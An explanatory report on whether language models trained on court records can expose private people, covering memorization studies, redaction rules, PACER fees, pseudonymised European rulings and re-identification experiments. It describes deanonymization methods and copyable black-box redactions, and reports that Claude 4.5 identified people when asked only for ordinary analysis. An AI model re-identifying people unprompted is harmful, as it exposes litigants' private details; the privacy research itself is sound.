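Chen and colleagues tested how much text the Pythia models had memorized from The Pile, the open dataset they were trained on, which includes a collection of American court opinions called FreeLaw. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each part of The Pile, gave each model 32 tokens from a sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Pythia 12B did so for 420 of the FreeLaw sequences, or about one in 700, and the much smaller Pythia 160M did so for 107. FreeLaw supplied 3.94% of the sequences that the larger model had memorized, less than the 5.9% it would have supplied if all 17 parts had contributed equally. Most of the sequences it memorized were structured text such as computer code.

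So court opinions were somewhat less prone to memorization than the average source in that collection. The figure of one in 700 could overstate the risk, because 32 tokens is below the usual minimum and some of the matches may be standard legal wording that the model would have predicted anyway. It could also understate the risk, because the test allowed one attempt and didn't count near-copies, and because many current models are larger than Pythia 12B. More importantly, the figure doesn't show what the 420 sequences contained. A quotation of the test for summary judgment would count the same as a witness's name and diagnosis.

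The second measurement does concern personal details. Wei and colleagues inserted passages into Hubble's training data, including the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, which introduce the applicant. They then tried to recover details about these people, varying how much the person asking was assumed to know already. When the prompt supplied most of the other details, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the missing one almost every time, even when its training data contained only 16 copies of the passage. Its accuracy fell sharply when the prompt supplied only a name.

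A user who already has most of a court document gains little from a model that can fill in the last detail. The realistic threat is a landlord who types in a tenant's name, and the models' recall was much worse with that kind of prompt. They still recalled some information, though, and Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models had memorized.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more reassuring result for personal data in general. Google used software to search for personal information in text that its Gemma 3 models had reproduced from training, and found none, even though the detection rules were broad enough to produce false alarms. This is good evidence that those models do not often recite contact details or identity numbers. It is weaker evidence about court records, where the harmful content is usually an ordinary sentence about a named person.

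In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) tested whether models rely on memorized cases when they answer legal questions. The experiment used CaseHOLD, the benchmark on which Henderson and colleagues had tested their Pile of Law model. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among five possible statements of law for each of 5,314 passages from court opinions and scored 0.744, where 1 is perfect. Arvin then had a smaller model replace the case names and citations in every passage with plausible invented ones. GPT-4o scored 0.728 on the altered passages and gave the same answer as before 88% of the time.

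This suggests that the model answered mostly by reading the passage, since a model that depended on recognizing the case name should have done much worse. Arvin says the result is not conclusive. The replacements changed only about 10% of a typical passage, so a model that had memorized an opinion could still have recognized it from the rest. The experiment also cannot show how much court text GPT-4o had memorized, because a model can answer a question by reading a passage even if it has memorized that passage.

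Nobody appears to have measured how often a model trained on real filings, with names intact, outputs a private detail when someone types in a name. This is the most important missing evidence in the debate about exclusion. Until someone measures it, we have to reason from the other experiments.

### A famous judgment and a single filing

Landmark judgments are repeated far more often than ordinary filings. *AutoLAW* (2021), a study of 1.7 million American federal opinions, found 1.5 million different passages that later opinions quoted or cited. The 5,000 most popular, under 0.5% of them, accounted for 19% of all such citations and appeared 560,000 times, an average of 112 times each. The same passages also appear outside federal opinions, in briefs, textbooks, news reports and law firm websites that the study didn't count, so a model is likely to memorize many of them.

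This memorization does little harm and some good. The popular passages mostly state rules of law, and users are better off if the model quotes those rules accurately. The people at risk are private individuals whose cases became famous for reasons unrelated to the accusations against them. The defendant in *Richmond Newspapers* is named in a Supreme Court opinion only because a judge closed the courtroom, and every legal website that copies the opinion repeats the facts of his prosecution. For someone in his position, a model that recalls the whole opinion is safer than one that recalls only part of it, because the full opinion includes the acquittal.

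An employment complaint that names a woman and describes her treatment for depression might appear only once in a training set of trillions of tokens. Its effect on the weights would be tiny, and training on later text tends to weaken it. Even if the model had partly memorized the passage, a user would be unlikely to supply the 50 tokens that come before it. A user who knew only her name would have a short prompt, and other people may share the name. Consistent with this, *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) found that recall of facts about people was substantially higher for well-known subjects than for obscure ones in all the models it tested.

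The 1/*p* formula for expected attempts is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer, such as a researcher with a copy of the book. The woman has some further protection because the landlord has nothing to check the answers against. If the model gives the correct diagnosis one time in five, a landlord who asks five times may get five different answers and have no way to tell which is true. The wrong answers can still hurt her, but that harm comes from a false statement about her, a separate problem that would remain if the filing had never been in the training data.

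This reasoning is less reassuring when a key fact is repeated, whether within one document or across several. In American litigation, the parties' names appear at the top of nearly every filing, so a case with 40 filings in the training data repeats the names, and often the subject of the dispute, 40 times. Frequency is also an imperfect guide to what a model memorizes. Chen and colleagues found that models had memorized some rare sequences but not some common ones. On three benchmarks, Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on the exact questions that had appeared just once in their training data, so a single exposure can have a measurable effect.

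Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble training set. If only the relative frequency of a text mattered, the 16 copies that were enough for memorization in Hubble would correspond to about 2,400 in Llama 3's data, far more than an ordinary lawsuit could supply. But larger models memorize text after fewer repeats, and Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many weights as the largest Hubble model. The true number is therefore probably below 2,400, but how far below is unknown.

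On this evidence, a model is unlikely to repeat what a single obscure filing says about a person. The risk is much greater for people whose cases were widely copied or reported in the news, including those whom a court later cleared. Excluding court records would help these people least, because much of the repetition comes from newspapers and other websites.

### Removing duplicates

If repetition causes memorization, removing duplicates is the obvious remedy. Developers already do this to save computing time and improve their models, so extending it to court text would take little extra work. It is particularly important for court text because a developer who combined the Common Pile, KL3M and *Common Corpus* would train a model on most of the American opinions in them three times.

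The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) reports that The Pile's makers tried to remove duplicates from two collections of web pages and deliberately repeated some other parts of the dataset. Removing duplicates more thoroughly reduces memorization but doesn't end it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) tested Pythia models trained on The Pile after duplicates were removed, and the models could still recite enough training passages for the researchers to study what the passages had in common.

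Deduplication also handles repetition in legal text poorly. Software that compares whole documents will remove the second copy of an opinion, but it will usually leave a paragraph that 300 other opinions quote, because each of those opinions is a different document. This hardly matters when the paragraph states a rule of law. Paraphrase is a more serious problem for the people named in records, because a docket, an indictment, a judgment and six news reports may all say that a certain man faced a fraud charge without any two of them sharing a sentence.

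Wei and colleagues tested a similar case by training a model on many differently worded versions of invented biographies instead of exact copies. The model still revealed the personal details. When the biographies appeared many times, someone who supplied only a name had more success extracting the details from this model than from one trained on exact copies. Varied wording seems to teach a model the fact itself instead of a particular string of words. Removing duplicates is therefore a good defence against a model reciting a filing, but a poor one against it revealing what a widely reported defendant was accused of.

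Developers can also place the most sensitive court text early in training, which the Hubble timing results suggest would make the model more likely to forget it. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for a different reason when they left case law out of the final training phase for the Common Pile models. Developers can also train on more text from other sources, so that court text makes up a smaller share of the data. Neither method would protect a person whose details are repeated across the open web, and neither has been tested on large models trained on real filings.

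### Removing names

Masking names targets the link between a person's name and the sensitive facts in a filing, which is what causes the harm. If a filing in the training data describes the depression of "the claimant" without naming her, the model may memorize every word and still not reveal her condition to a landlord who types in her name. Masking also works on paraphrases of the filing as long as the developer masks the names in every version, but that would mean processing news reports as well as court files.

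Removing names from the training data may reduce a model's legal skill only slightly. GPT-4o's score fell by less than two points when Arvin gave it invented case names, so it did not need the real ones to understand the passage. This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-4o had been trained on text with the names left in. A developer would also have to keep the names of cases while removing those of witnesses and private parties.

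Masking will always miss some names, and the facts it leaves in may let a determined reader work out who the person is, for example by searching the web. But a missed name does less damage in training than in publication, because a model's recall depends on repetition, while one mention in a published file is enough to expose someone. If software caught 95% of the mentions of a name that appeared 40 times across a set of filings, about two would remain. In the Hubble tests, near-perfect recovery took about 16 copies, even with most of the other details already in the prompt. A filter that would be unacceptable for a court's website could therefore still remove most of the risk from a training set.

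## Redaction in United States federal court filings

Whoever files a document in a US federal court, usually a lawyer, should remove some personal details before filing it. The amount of masking left for an AI developer depends on which details the rules cover and how carefully filers follow them.

### What filers must remove

In 2001, the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, adopted a policy of putting case files online with personal identifiers removed. The E-Government Act of 2002 required the Supreme Court to write privacy rules for electronic filing. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 and its criminal counterpart, Rule 49.1, took effect in December 2007. Both are on the website of PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), the paid system the public uses to read federal filings.

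| Detail | What a public filing may still show |
|---|---|
| Social Security or taxpayer number | Last four digits |
| Birth date | Year |
| Name of a child | Initials |
| Financial account number | Last four digits |
| Home address (criminal cases only) | City and state |

The filer is responsible for redaction. Under the committee note to Rule 5.2, the clerk "is not required to review documents" for compliance, so a number that a lawyer overlooks goes online with the rest of the filing. People who file their own details unredacted waive the rule's protection for those details, though anyone who does so by mistake can ask the court for help.

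The redaction rules have wide exemptions. Filers need not redact the record of an agency proceeding, the official record of a state-court case, or the record of any court that did not require redaction when it first received the document. Prisoners who challenge their detention without a lawyer are also exempt. PACER's text of Rule 49.1 also exempts warrants, charging documents and the affidavits that support them. A criminal complaint can therefore include a suspect's full birth date and home address before any court has weighed the evidence.

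Filers don't have to redact documents in Social Security and immigration cases, but only the parties and their lawyers can open the full file remotely. Anyone else must use a terminal at a courthouse. This deliberate practical obscurity keeps the files away from software that copies documents in bulk. The judge's decision stays online, however, and a decision on disability benefits may describe the claimant's illness at length. A committee of the Judicial Conference has encouraged courts to remove private parties' names from such decisions, according to *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026) by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm.

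In ordinary cases, the rules do not require lawyers to redact adults' names, health information, employers, accusations against them, driver's licence numbers or immigrant registration numbers. The drafters advised lawyers to warn clients that anything not sealed or redacted would be available over the internet. They left further protection to judges, who can seal a document or order more redaction for good cause. Lists of identifiers to redact guard against identity theft, because a thief needs numbers. They do much less for a person who fears that a chatbot will connect their name with a diagnosis or an accusation, because an ordinary sentence is enough to do that.

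### How often filers miss something

Congress required the courts to report every two years on whether the rules were working. By 2022 they had produced three reports, Senator Ron Wyden complained in a letter that year, and the last came five months after his office asked for copies of the earlier ones. The letter also cited a study completed by the Federal Judicial Center in 2015, whose researchers examined 3.9 million documents filed during one month of 2013 and found that 5,437 of them, or 0.14%, contained at least one Social Security number. If that month was typical, filers were putting about 65,000 such documents online each year.

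Some of the documents may have broken no rule, given the exemptions and the waiver. However, the count covered only Social Security numbers, not children's names or birth dates.

The Center's newest study, published on May 21, 2026, covered the whole list: Social Security and individual taxpayer numbers, birth dates, minors' names, account numbers and, in criminal cases, home addresses. The researchers also examined whether the problem is worse in filings by people without lawyers, bankruptcy claims, and cases that arrive from state courts with their old files attached, among others, and measured how often judges print full names in Social Security and immigration decisions.

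The Center found most of the improperly unredacted Social Security numbers in attachments and exhibits, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). This is probably because a lawyer drafts a motion with the redaction rule in mind, then attaches 200 pages of tax returns and hospital bills that somebody else wrote. A developer could therefore leave out exhibits and keep the briefs. This would remove most of the unredacted numbers and many of the medical and financial papers from the training set, but little law, because exhibits are evidence and the legal argument is in the briefs.

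Numbers missed in redaction are also the easiest errors for a developer to fix. Social Security numbers have nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, so simple pattern-matching software finds most of them, though it cannot tell a child's name from an adult's.

The same draft, published in August 2026, would require civil and criminal filers to remove Social Security numbers completely, because the committees concluded that even the last four digits are useful to identity thieves. Filers would also have to remove employer identification numbers, which small businesses and families with domestic workers use. Bankruptcy filings would keep the last four digits. In all three kinds of case, filers would use a pseudonym instead of a child's initials, and the rule would explicitly cover exhibits and attachments.

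The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) had asked for the change on children's names. It told the criminal rules committee that people who exploit children sometimes follow federal criminal filings to identify victims, then contact and harass them. The proposal does not settle what happens when a child turns 18 during a case, which judges now handle with individual orders. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, and the changes cannot take effect before December 1, 2028. Filings already online, including those in existing training sets, would stay as they are.

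### Text under the black box

Some filers try to redact a PDF but only draw a black rectangle over the words. The words are still in the file, and anyone can copy them and paste them elsewhere. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, reports in *What is X-Ray and what are "bad redactions"?* that it encounters this almost every day.

The non-profit's detector, X-Ray, looks for rectangles in a PDF and checks whether there are letters underneath. The Free Law Project's *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* explains that the organisation has run the tool on millions of files and wants to use the results to educate the public. X-Ray's maker wrote on the forum Hacker News that the results were not yet out, so there is no rate of failed redactions to compare with the rate for Social Security numbers.

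In December 2025 the fault became national news as the Justice Department was releasing its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Social media users showed that they could copy blacked-out text from one of the documents, a filing in a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The hidden passage alleged payments to witnesses. X-Ray, which detects this mistake, had been available for years. Snyk's *x-ray* page, on a site that rates software packages, lists a release from May 2023. A later batch of some three million pages left victims' names in plain view, according to Michigan Public (2026). Tools like X-Ray would not catch that error.

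A failed redaction is worse in a training set than on a screen, because software that converts PDFs into training text commonly reads the words stored in the file and ignores shapes drawn over them. The hidden text then appears in its original place, with no sign that anyone meant to remove it. Scanned pages are safer because the software has to recognise letters from the image, where the box covers them. Developers who use court PDFs could run X-Ray before extracting the text and drop whatever lies under a box, which would take little effort.

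Even when a redaction deletes the letters, the exact width of the gap can sometimes reveal a short name, because only certain names fit. This is a danger for people whose files someone studies closely, but it hardly matters for training, since converting a page to plain text normally discards the spacing.

### PACER fees and the Open Courts Act

Fees are the only remaining source of practical obscurity for most federal filings. PACER charges for each page, as Court Watch's *Freeing the Courts* notes. The long-standing rate is ten cents a page, capped at $3 for most documents. Judges' opinions are free, and users who accrue $30 or less in a quarter pay nothing. The fees brought in $154.1 million in fiscal 2025, according to the *Group letter on the Open Courts Act* (2026) from Fix the Court, which campaigns for more open federal courts.

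On those terms, a landlord can read several of a tenant's old filings for free, while a company that wants a million long documents would owe up to $3 million. The fee therefore does little to deter a nosy individual and a fair amount to deter bulk copying, though a leading AI developer could afford it far more easily than a university could.

Some documents also become free despite PACER's fee. When someone using the Free Law Project's software buys a document from PACER, the software saves a copy to RECAP, the free archive on which KL3M drew. The archive therefore favours cases that some lawyer, reporter or researcher wanted to read, and these are also the cases most likely to appear elsewhere on the web. Filings from a dispute between two neighbours that nobody looked up may never have left PACER.

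Commercial services also copy filings. In *Protecting Personal Identifiers within Court Filed Documents* (2024), John Domurad, the clerk of a federal court in New York State, warned lawyers that legal and business platforms were increasingly capturing documents immediately after filing. A lawyer who notices a mistake the next morning can get the court's copy corrected, but the other copies stay online until each host, including CourtListener, removes its copy under its own policy.

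Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Open Courts Act of 2026 on June 2. It would replace PACER and the separate system that lawyers use for filing with a single platform that is free to read, and pay for it with filing fees and an annual charge on government agencies, Courthouse News reported. According to Fix the Court (2026), the courts would have five to six years to remove the paywall and improve security, and hackers have broken into the present system more than once. The courts announced in March 2026 that they were already working on a replacement, but Fix the Court doubts that they will deliver it without supervision by Congress.

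Joe Mullin argues for the bill in *Court Records Should Be Free*, a June 2026 post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Mullin says the fees make it hard for people on low incomes to see and understand what their public servants do. This is a strong objection to relying on fees to protect privacy, because they shut out a tenant trying to learn how courts treat evictions but do not stop a company with a large budget.

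The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in December 2020, Justia reported, and the Senate Judiciary Committee backed another in 2021, but Congress left it out of the December 2022 spending bill. The Senate referred the *Open Courts Act of 2026* (S. 4667) to the same committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If it did pass, far more would depend on redaction. The filings in the neighbours' quarrel would become as easy to copy as those in a famous case, and whether private details ended up in a training set would depend mainly on the filer's care. Wyden seems to see free access and redaction as connected, since his complaint in 2022 prompted the proposal to remove Social Security numbers in full. Free access with careless redaction would leave the people in the files worse off than they are under the present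 system.

### One filing, before and after

Suppose a mother, Elena Marsh, sues a school district. She claims that staff at Hollis Creek Elementary let other children torment her son Tobias after he had a seizure in class. The people and the school are invented, but lawsuits like this are common.

| Detail | Lawyer's draft | Public filing today | Under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Elena Marsh | Elena Marsh | Elena Marsh |
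| Her Social Security number | All nine digits | Last four digits | Nothing |
| Child | Tobias Marsh | T.M. | A pseudonym, such as Sam Doe |
| His birth date | March 14, 2017 | 2017 | 2017 |
| School | Hollis Creek Elementary | Hollis Creek Elementary | Hollis Creek Elementary |
| His health | Epilepsy, seizure in class | Epilepsy, seizure in class | Epilepsy, seizure in class |
| Accusation | A named teacher laughed | A named teacher laughed | A named teacher laughed |

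The lawyer has complied fully, but the boy is still easy to find. If the school has 400 pupils in six grades, each grade has about 65 or 70, and a birth year narrows the search to one or two grades. Very few of those children will have the initials T.M. and a mother named Elena Marsh. The pseudonym would help less than it seems to, because the filing would still name the mother and the school. Two lawyers' associations similarly told the committee on criminal rules that a child's gender is more revealing when a filing also identifies the adults around the child.

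A developer who downloads the public filing receives everything in the third column. The rule mostly removed details that the developer's software could have found on its own. The filing still names a mother in the same paragraph as her son's epilepsy, and a teacher beside an accusation that no court has tested. The extraction experiments suggest that a model is unlikely to repeat this to someone who types in "Elena Marsh", unless later filings or local newspapers contain the same information.

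The teacher is arguably worse off than the boy, because the rule reduces a child's name to initials but leaves an adult's in full, and a model may learn the accusation but not the verdict. If a developer replaced the names of the mother, child, teacher and school with consistent placeholders, the filing would still show what a parent must prove to hold a district responsible for bullying. A federal judge can order similar redactions for good cause, but only case by case, whereas some European courts remove the parties' names from every judgment they publish.

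## Rulings published without names, and attempts to restore the names

Courts in Switzerland, Germany and France publish decisions without the names of the people involved, and Japan has passed a law to build a similar database. The courts usually call this anonymisation, but most of it is pseudonymisation, because a clerk or a program replaces each name with initials, a letter or a role and leaves the facts of the case in the text. Developers can therefore collect legal reasoning without most of the names that American filers leave in. The protection depends on how hard it is for a reader or a model to work out the names.

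### Four countries that mask names

No general federal rule requires Swiss courts to mask names, as the lawyer Daniel Kettiger explains in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (2022). Statutes require it of the federal courts, a few cantons have their own rules, and elsewhere lawyers derive the duty from data protection law. In 2014 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that masking normally protects people well enough if it keeps uninvolved outsiders from identifying them by chance. The court accepted that someone who does research may always be able to identify a party.

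Kettiger (2024), in *Verantwortlichkeit und Vorgehen von sekundären Entscheiddatenbanken bei mangelhaft anonymisierten Urteilen*, quotes a more detailed ruling from January 2024. Under that ruling, courts should mask the names of private individuals, but not those of lawyers, lower courts, authorities or places. Sometimes they must also hide details that would make a person very easy to find, and they should take particular care with young people and victims of sexual offences. The text must still make sense, even if that means someone who already knows the case could recognise a party.

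The 2014 standard relies on practical obscurity. It assumes that most outsiders will find a name only by accident, because few will bother to do the research. That assumption weakens if software can do the research in minutes.

Germany has no single statute on what courts must mask or how. Each court decides for itself, often masks by hand, and sometimes uses several methods in one decision, according to *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023). The work is slow, and German courts put only 2.3% of their decisions on free official portals over the decade before the study. Swiss courts also often cite the effort of masking as a reason not to publish, according to Hürlimann and Kettiger's *Anonymisierung von Urteilen*. Removing names can therefore limit open justice, because courts that lack the staff to do it may publish nothing.

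Software could reduce that cost. A team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg is training language models to mask rulings automatically. In *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, Evert (2025) describes automatic masking as the only way to publish as many as 1.5 million German verdicts a year. In tests, the software caught 98.9% of direct identifiers in tenancy cases and 99.11% in traffic cases. But if a verdict contains 20 identifiers and the software has a 99% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A single missed identifier may be enough to expose the person once the verdict is on a court's website.

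France has gone furthest in giving software access to court decisions with the names removed. Under a justice reform law of March 23, 2019, courts must remove the names of parties and other private persons before they release a decision, along with other identifying details if publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy. The Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, runs a free database called Judilibre. It opened in 2021 with the court's own decisions and now also includes decisions from appeal courts and some courts of first instance. Developers can download decisions in bulk through a programming interface.

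Judges' names normally stay in French decisions, but the same law forbids people to reuse them to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how judges decide. The ban also covers court clerks, and offenders face up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld it in 2019, accepting that profiling judges could lead litigants to shop for a favourable court or put pressure on judges. The ban doesn't mention AI training, but it applies to reuse with either the forbidden purpose or the forbidden effect, so it might cover a chatbot that had learned to describe how a named judge decides custody cases. The ban is also hard to reconcile with open justice, since one reason to publish judgments is to let people see whether particular judges are fair.

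Japan's parliament passed a law on the use of civil court information in May 2025. Until then, Japanese courts had put only a small share of their civil judgments online. Under the law, the justice minister designates an organisation that receives judgments from the courts in electronic form, replaces names and other identifying details, and supplies the results for a fee. The law must take effect by the end of May 2027. It covers only civil cases, so it will not produce a database of convictions. A single supplier could tell its customers when it has corrected a badly masked judgment, which is much harder when copies are scattered across the web.

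### People who tried to restore the names

In 2019, the Swiss researchers Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter tried to identify the drug companies that had challenged official price decisions in the Federal Supreme Court. They collected all 122,218 of the court's decisions available online from 2000 to 2018 and added decisions from a lower federal court and the Federal Office of Public Health, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*. The rulings hid the names of the companies and their medicines but kept medical details that also appeared in the health office's public data. Using software and manual searches, the researchers identified the companies and medicines in 84% of the cases in under an hour.

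The 84% covers only the drug-price cases in the collection, and the researchers were looking for companies. Private people are usually harder to find because no public register describes their disputes. Kettiger describes two related Swiss projects that suggest the same. One matched rulings on public contracts with a database of tenders and identified some of the bidders. The other linked rulings on rail, shipping and air accidents to the official accident reports but could not name anyone involved. In 2022 Kettiger provisionally concluded that nobody could build a general tool for restoring names to rulings at a reasonable cost, though attempts in narrow fields sometimes worked, especially when a ruling contained a case or register number.

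Deuber and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They started with about 356,000 decisions from the German states' portals and kept civil and criminal cases from 2016 to 2020 that students could read in the time allowed. From these they chose 50 that showed a range of masking methods. They left out the federal courts, whose cases attract more press. Using the web, 54 law students tried to restore the masked details, with no instructions on method and at most 35 minutes per decision.

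The 50 decisions contained 484 masked items, including companies, towns and authorities as well as people. The students gave confident answers for 184 of them. The researchers did not have the original texts, so two of them checked the answers against public sources and confirmed 120, about a quarter of all the items. The table compares how often the students could attack each kind of masking with how often each kind appeared among the confirmed answers.

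| How the court masked the detail | Example | Share of chances to attack | Share of confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept part of it, such as real initials | A. K. | 23% | 45% |
| Wrote a role from the start | the claimant | 23% | 12% |
| Replaced all of it with a neutral filler | X | 29% | 15% |
| Replaced part of it with a neutral filler | 00.00.2021 | 13% | 13% |
| Replaced all of it with a label | City1 | 9% | 8% |
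| Replaced part of it with a label | Company1 Inc. | 4% | 8% |

Real initials were by far the weakest method, although some German courts still dismiss complaints because they consider initials sufficient. The masking method explains only part of the result. In just over half of the confirmations, the court had left in a detail that fitted only one person or organisation, such as an athlete's placing at a particular tournament. Another fifth followed from legal rules. For example, if only one town in a court's district begins with B, writing "B." does not hide which town is meant. In some decisions the court had masked a name everywhere but one place.

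Of the sources that the students cited, 23% were news reports and 21% were websites of the people and organisations involved. People's names were harder to restore than other details. They made up 37% of the opportunities for attack but 24% of the confirmed successes. Payments to students came to about €7 for each attempt on a decision. The researchers argue that so little effort must count as reasonable, which would mean that the details were not anonymous in the legal sense.

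These results make German practice as a whole look worse than it is, because the researchers picked decisions to cover every masking method, and a decision with more masked items gave the students more to find. Evert reports a very different result from a later German test. Six people spent up to 35 minutes each on ten district-court verdicts, which the team had chosen for their many risky details, and did not correctly identify any private person. They did identify an insurance company from the format of a reference number and a city from its rent index. They also produced many false matches, including a press report of a similar accident whose date was off by exactly one month.

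The verdicts in that test came from the lowest level of the German courts, where most disputes are of little interest to outsiders. In another test, the Erlangen team remasked 17 verdicts from more prominent cases, replacing the real details with realistic invented ones. Attackers still succeeded with a few, mostly because newspapers had covered the case, and courts can't mask press coverage.

Ordinary masking can also fail in cases that attracted no press. Kettiger describes two Swiss rulings in which the courts masked the names correctly but left in details that identified a person. In one, the employer, an unusual job title, a project abbreviation and the dates of employment together led to the person's page on the employer's website. In the other, the court described an association in almost the same words as the association's own website and stated which office the person held in it.

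According to the same talk, the operators of entscheidsuche.ch, a Swiss site that copies rulings from court websites, deliberately do not check whether a court has masked a ruling properly, because checking might make them responsible for whatever they missed. If someone complains with good reason, they remove the ruling, tell the court and ask Google to block it. In Germany, the operator of the free database openJur won a similar dispute. The Hamburg Regional Court decided that third parties who republish a badly masked decision for journalistic purposes should not be liable, according to Heise's *Anonymization error*. Both arrangements depend on being able to take a document down, which does not help once a model has trained on it.

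### What language models could do in 2023

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, ran the only one of these experiments that set language models to work on masked rulings. They worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which alone knows who the parties are and agreed to check a limited number of answers. They used three sets of text:

- 7,673 of the court's rulings from 2019, which are realistic but mostly have no known answer.
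- Seven rulings whose subjects the researchers had already identified by hand, with about 100 related news articles for each.
- 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the person's name masked, where the answer is always known.

They also needed a way to score near misses, and devised several measures. The partial name score counts an answer as correct if any part of the name matches, so "Max Orwell" passes for "George Orwell". Another score looks only at the last name. Their main measure combines the two and gives the last name more weight:

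weighted score = 0.35 × partial name score + 0.65 × last name score

A model was allowed five guesses and passed if any of them matched. The researchers also measured the distance between the best guess and the true name, which is the number of letters they would have to change to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the name. "Alice Cooper" is two letters away from "Alina Cooper", which has 12 characters, so the distance is about 0.17. These measures are lenient, because a matching first name alone does not identify a person.

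On Wikipedia biographies, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a partial name score of 0.71 and a weighted score of 0.65, and GPT-3.5 had a weighted score of 0.46. Models did better when they were larger, had more of the text to read, or had been trained to follow instructions. Rewording the biographies lowered the scores only slightly, so the models were not relying on the exact wording they had seen in training.

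On the 7,673 rulings, only two models gave any correct answers, and they named one person. Both were small models trained on legal text, with 561 million weights each. Most of the other answers were blank, single letters or words copied from the ruling. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now".

The models did better on Wikipedia partly because the people there were more famous. The researchers chose people with long biographies, as a sign of importance, and a model has read about such people many times. The rulings test was also a weak test of what the best models of 2023 could do. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it answered each time that the person was not named in the text. GPT-4 may not have known who the people were, or OpenAI may have trained it not to guess.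 The two models that named someone had less than a thousandth of the 1.8 trillion weights that the paper lists for GPT-4.

For the seven rulings with known answers, no model named anyone correctly without the news articles. The researchers then put the articles into a searchable collection with 1,000 unrelated ones, used software to pick the passages most similar to each ruling, and gave these to the models. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, but each gave a full name in only one case. One article was rarely enough, because different reports mentioned different facts about the person.

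This test left out the hardest step, finding the articles on the open web. The researchers had found them by searching for the names, which they already knew. Nyffenegger and colleagues warned that retrieval could raise the risk of re-identification and urged courts to repeat such tests regularly before publishing rulings.

### Models that search the web

By 2026, widely available models could run their own searches, read the results and decide what to look for next. Four papers from that year measure how well these systems, called agents, identify people from text without names. None of the papers used court rulings.

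*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examines interviews about the use of AI that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and an agent with web search linked six of those to a specific publication. Some of these publications were theses, which have one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

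Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, went back to the same interviews and identified nine of 33 scientists, with two wrong answers. They also took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers note that people who publish such links are easier to identify than most.

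The most quoted comparison in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is between GPT-5 and an older, purpose-built algorithm, and it did not involve a web search. Agents received two of a person's film ratings, with small errors added, and had to find that person's record among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and the algorithm 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the algorithm. The nearest legal equivalent is the Swiss study of drug prices, in which researchers matched masked rulings with an official database.

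In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues did let an agent search the web. They gave it 40 search histories from AOL, an early internet company, all from people who had repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence. In a third test, with invented records and no web search, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the user had asked only for an ordinary analysis. A lawyer who asks an agent for background on a masked ruling might therefore receive the name without asking for it.

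Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, ran the largest test and the one that best separates memory from search. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and asked 15 combinations of models and settings to name the person behind each one. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them more than 88% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page.

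The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. When Wen and Li counted only the answers that a model had marked as highly confident, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for six of the search-enabled configurations. Users can ignore the less confident answers, so errors give less protection than they did in the Erlangen test, where the attackers had many false leads and no reliable way to reject them.

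How much of this applies to masked rulings depends on the litigant. Like an interview, a ruling combines a job, a place and a sequence of events that may fit only one person, and it often adds exact dates and sums of money. But the people in all four studies had left searchable traces, such as publications, profiles or personal websites, and the AgentDoxx interviews drew on those pages. An ordinary tenant may have left no traces that mention the dispute. The 2026 results probably carry over well to surgeons, academics, company directors and anyone whose case was in the news. The Erlangen test is still the better guide for the tenant, although its attackers had 35 minutes and an agent can run for as long as someone pays for it.

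### The European test for anonymity

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether a masked ruling still counts as personal data is also a legal question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a new draft test for anonymity on July 7, 2026, alongside draft guidelines on web scraping. It took comments until October 30, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

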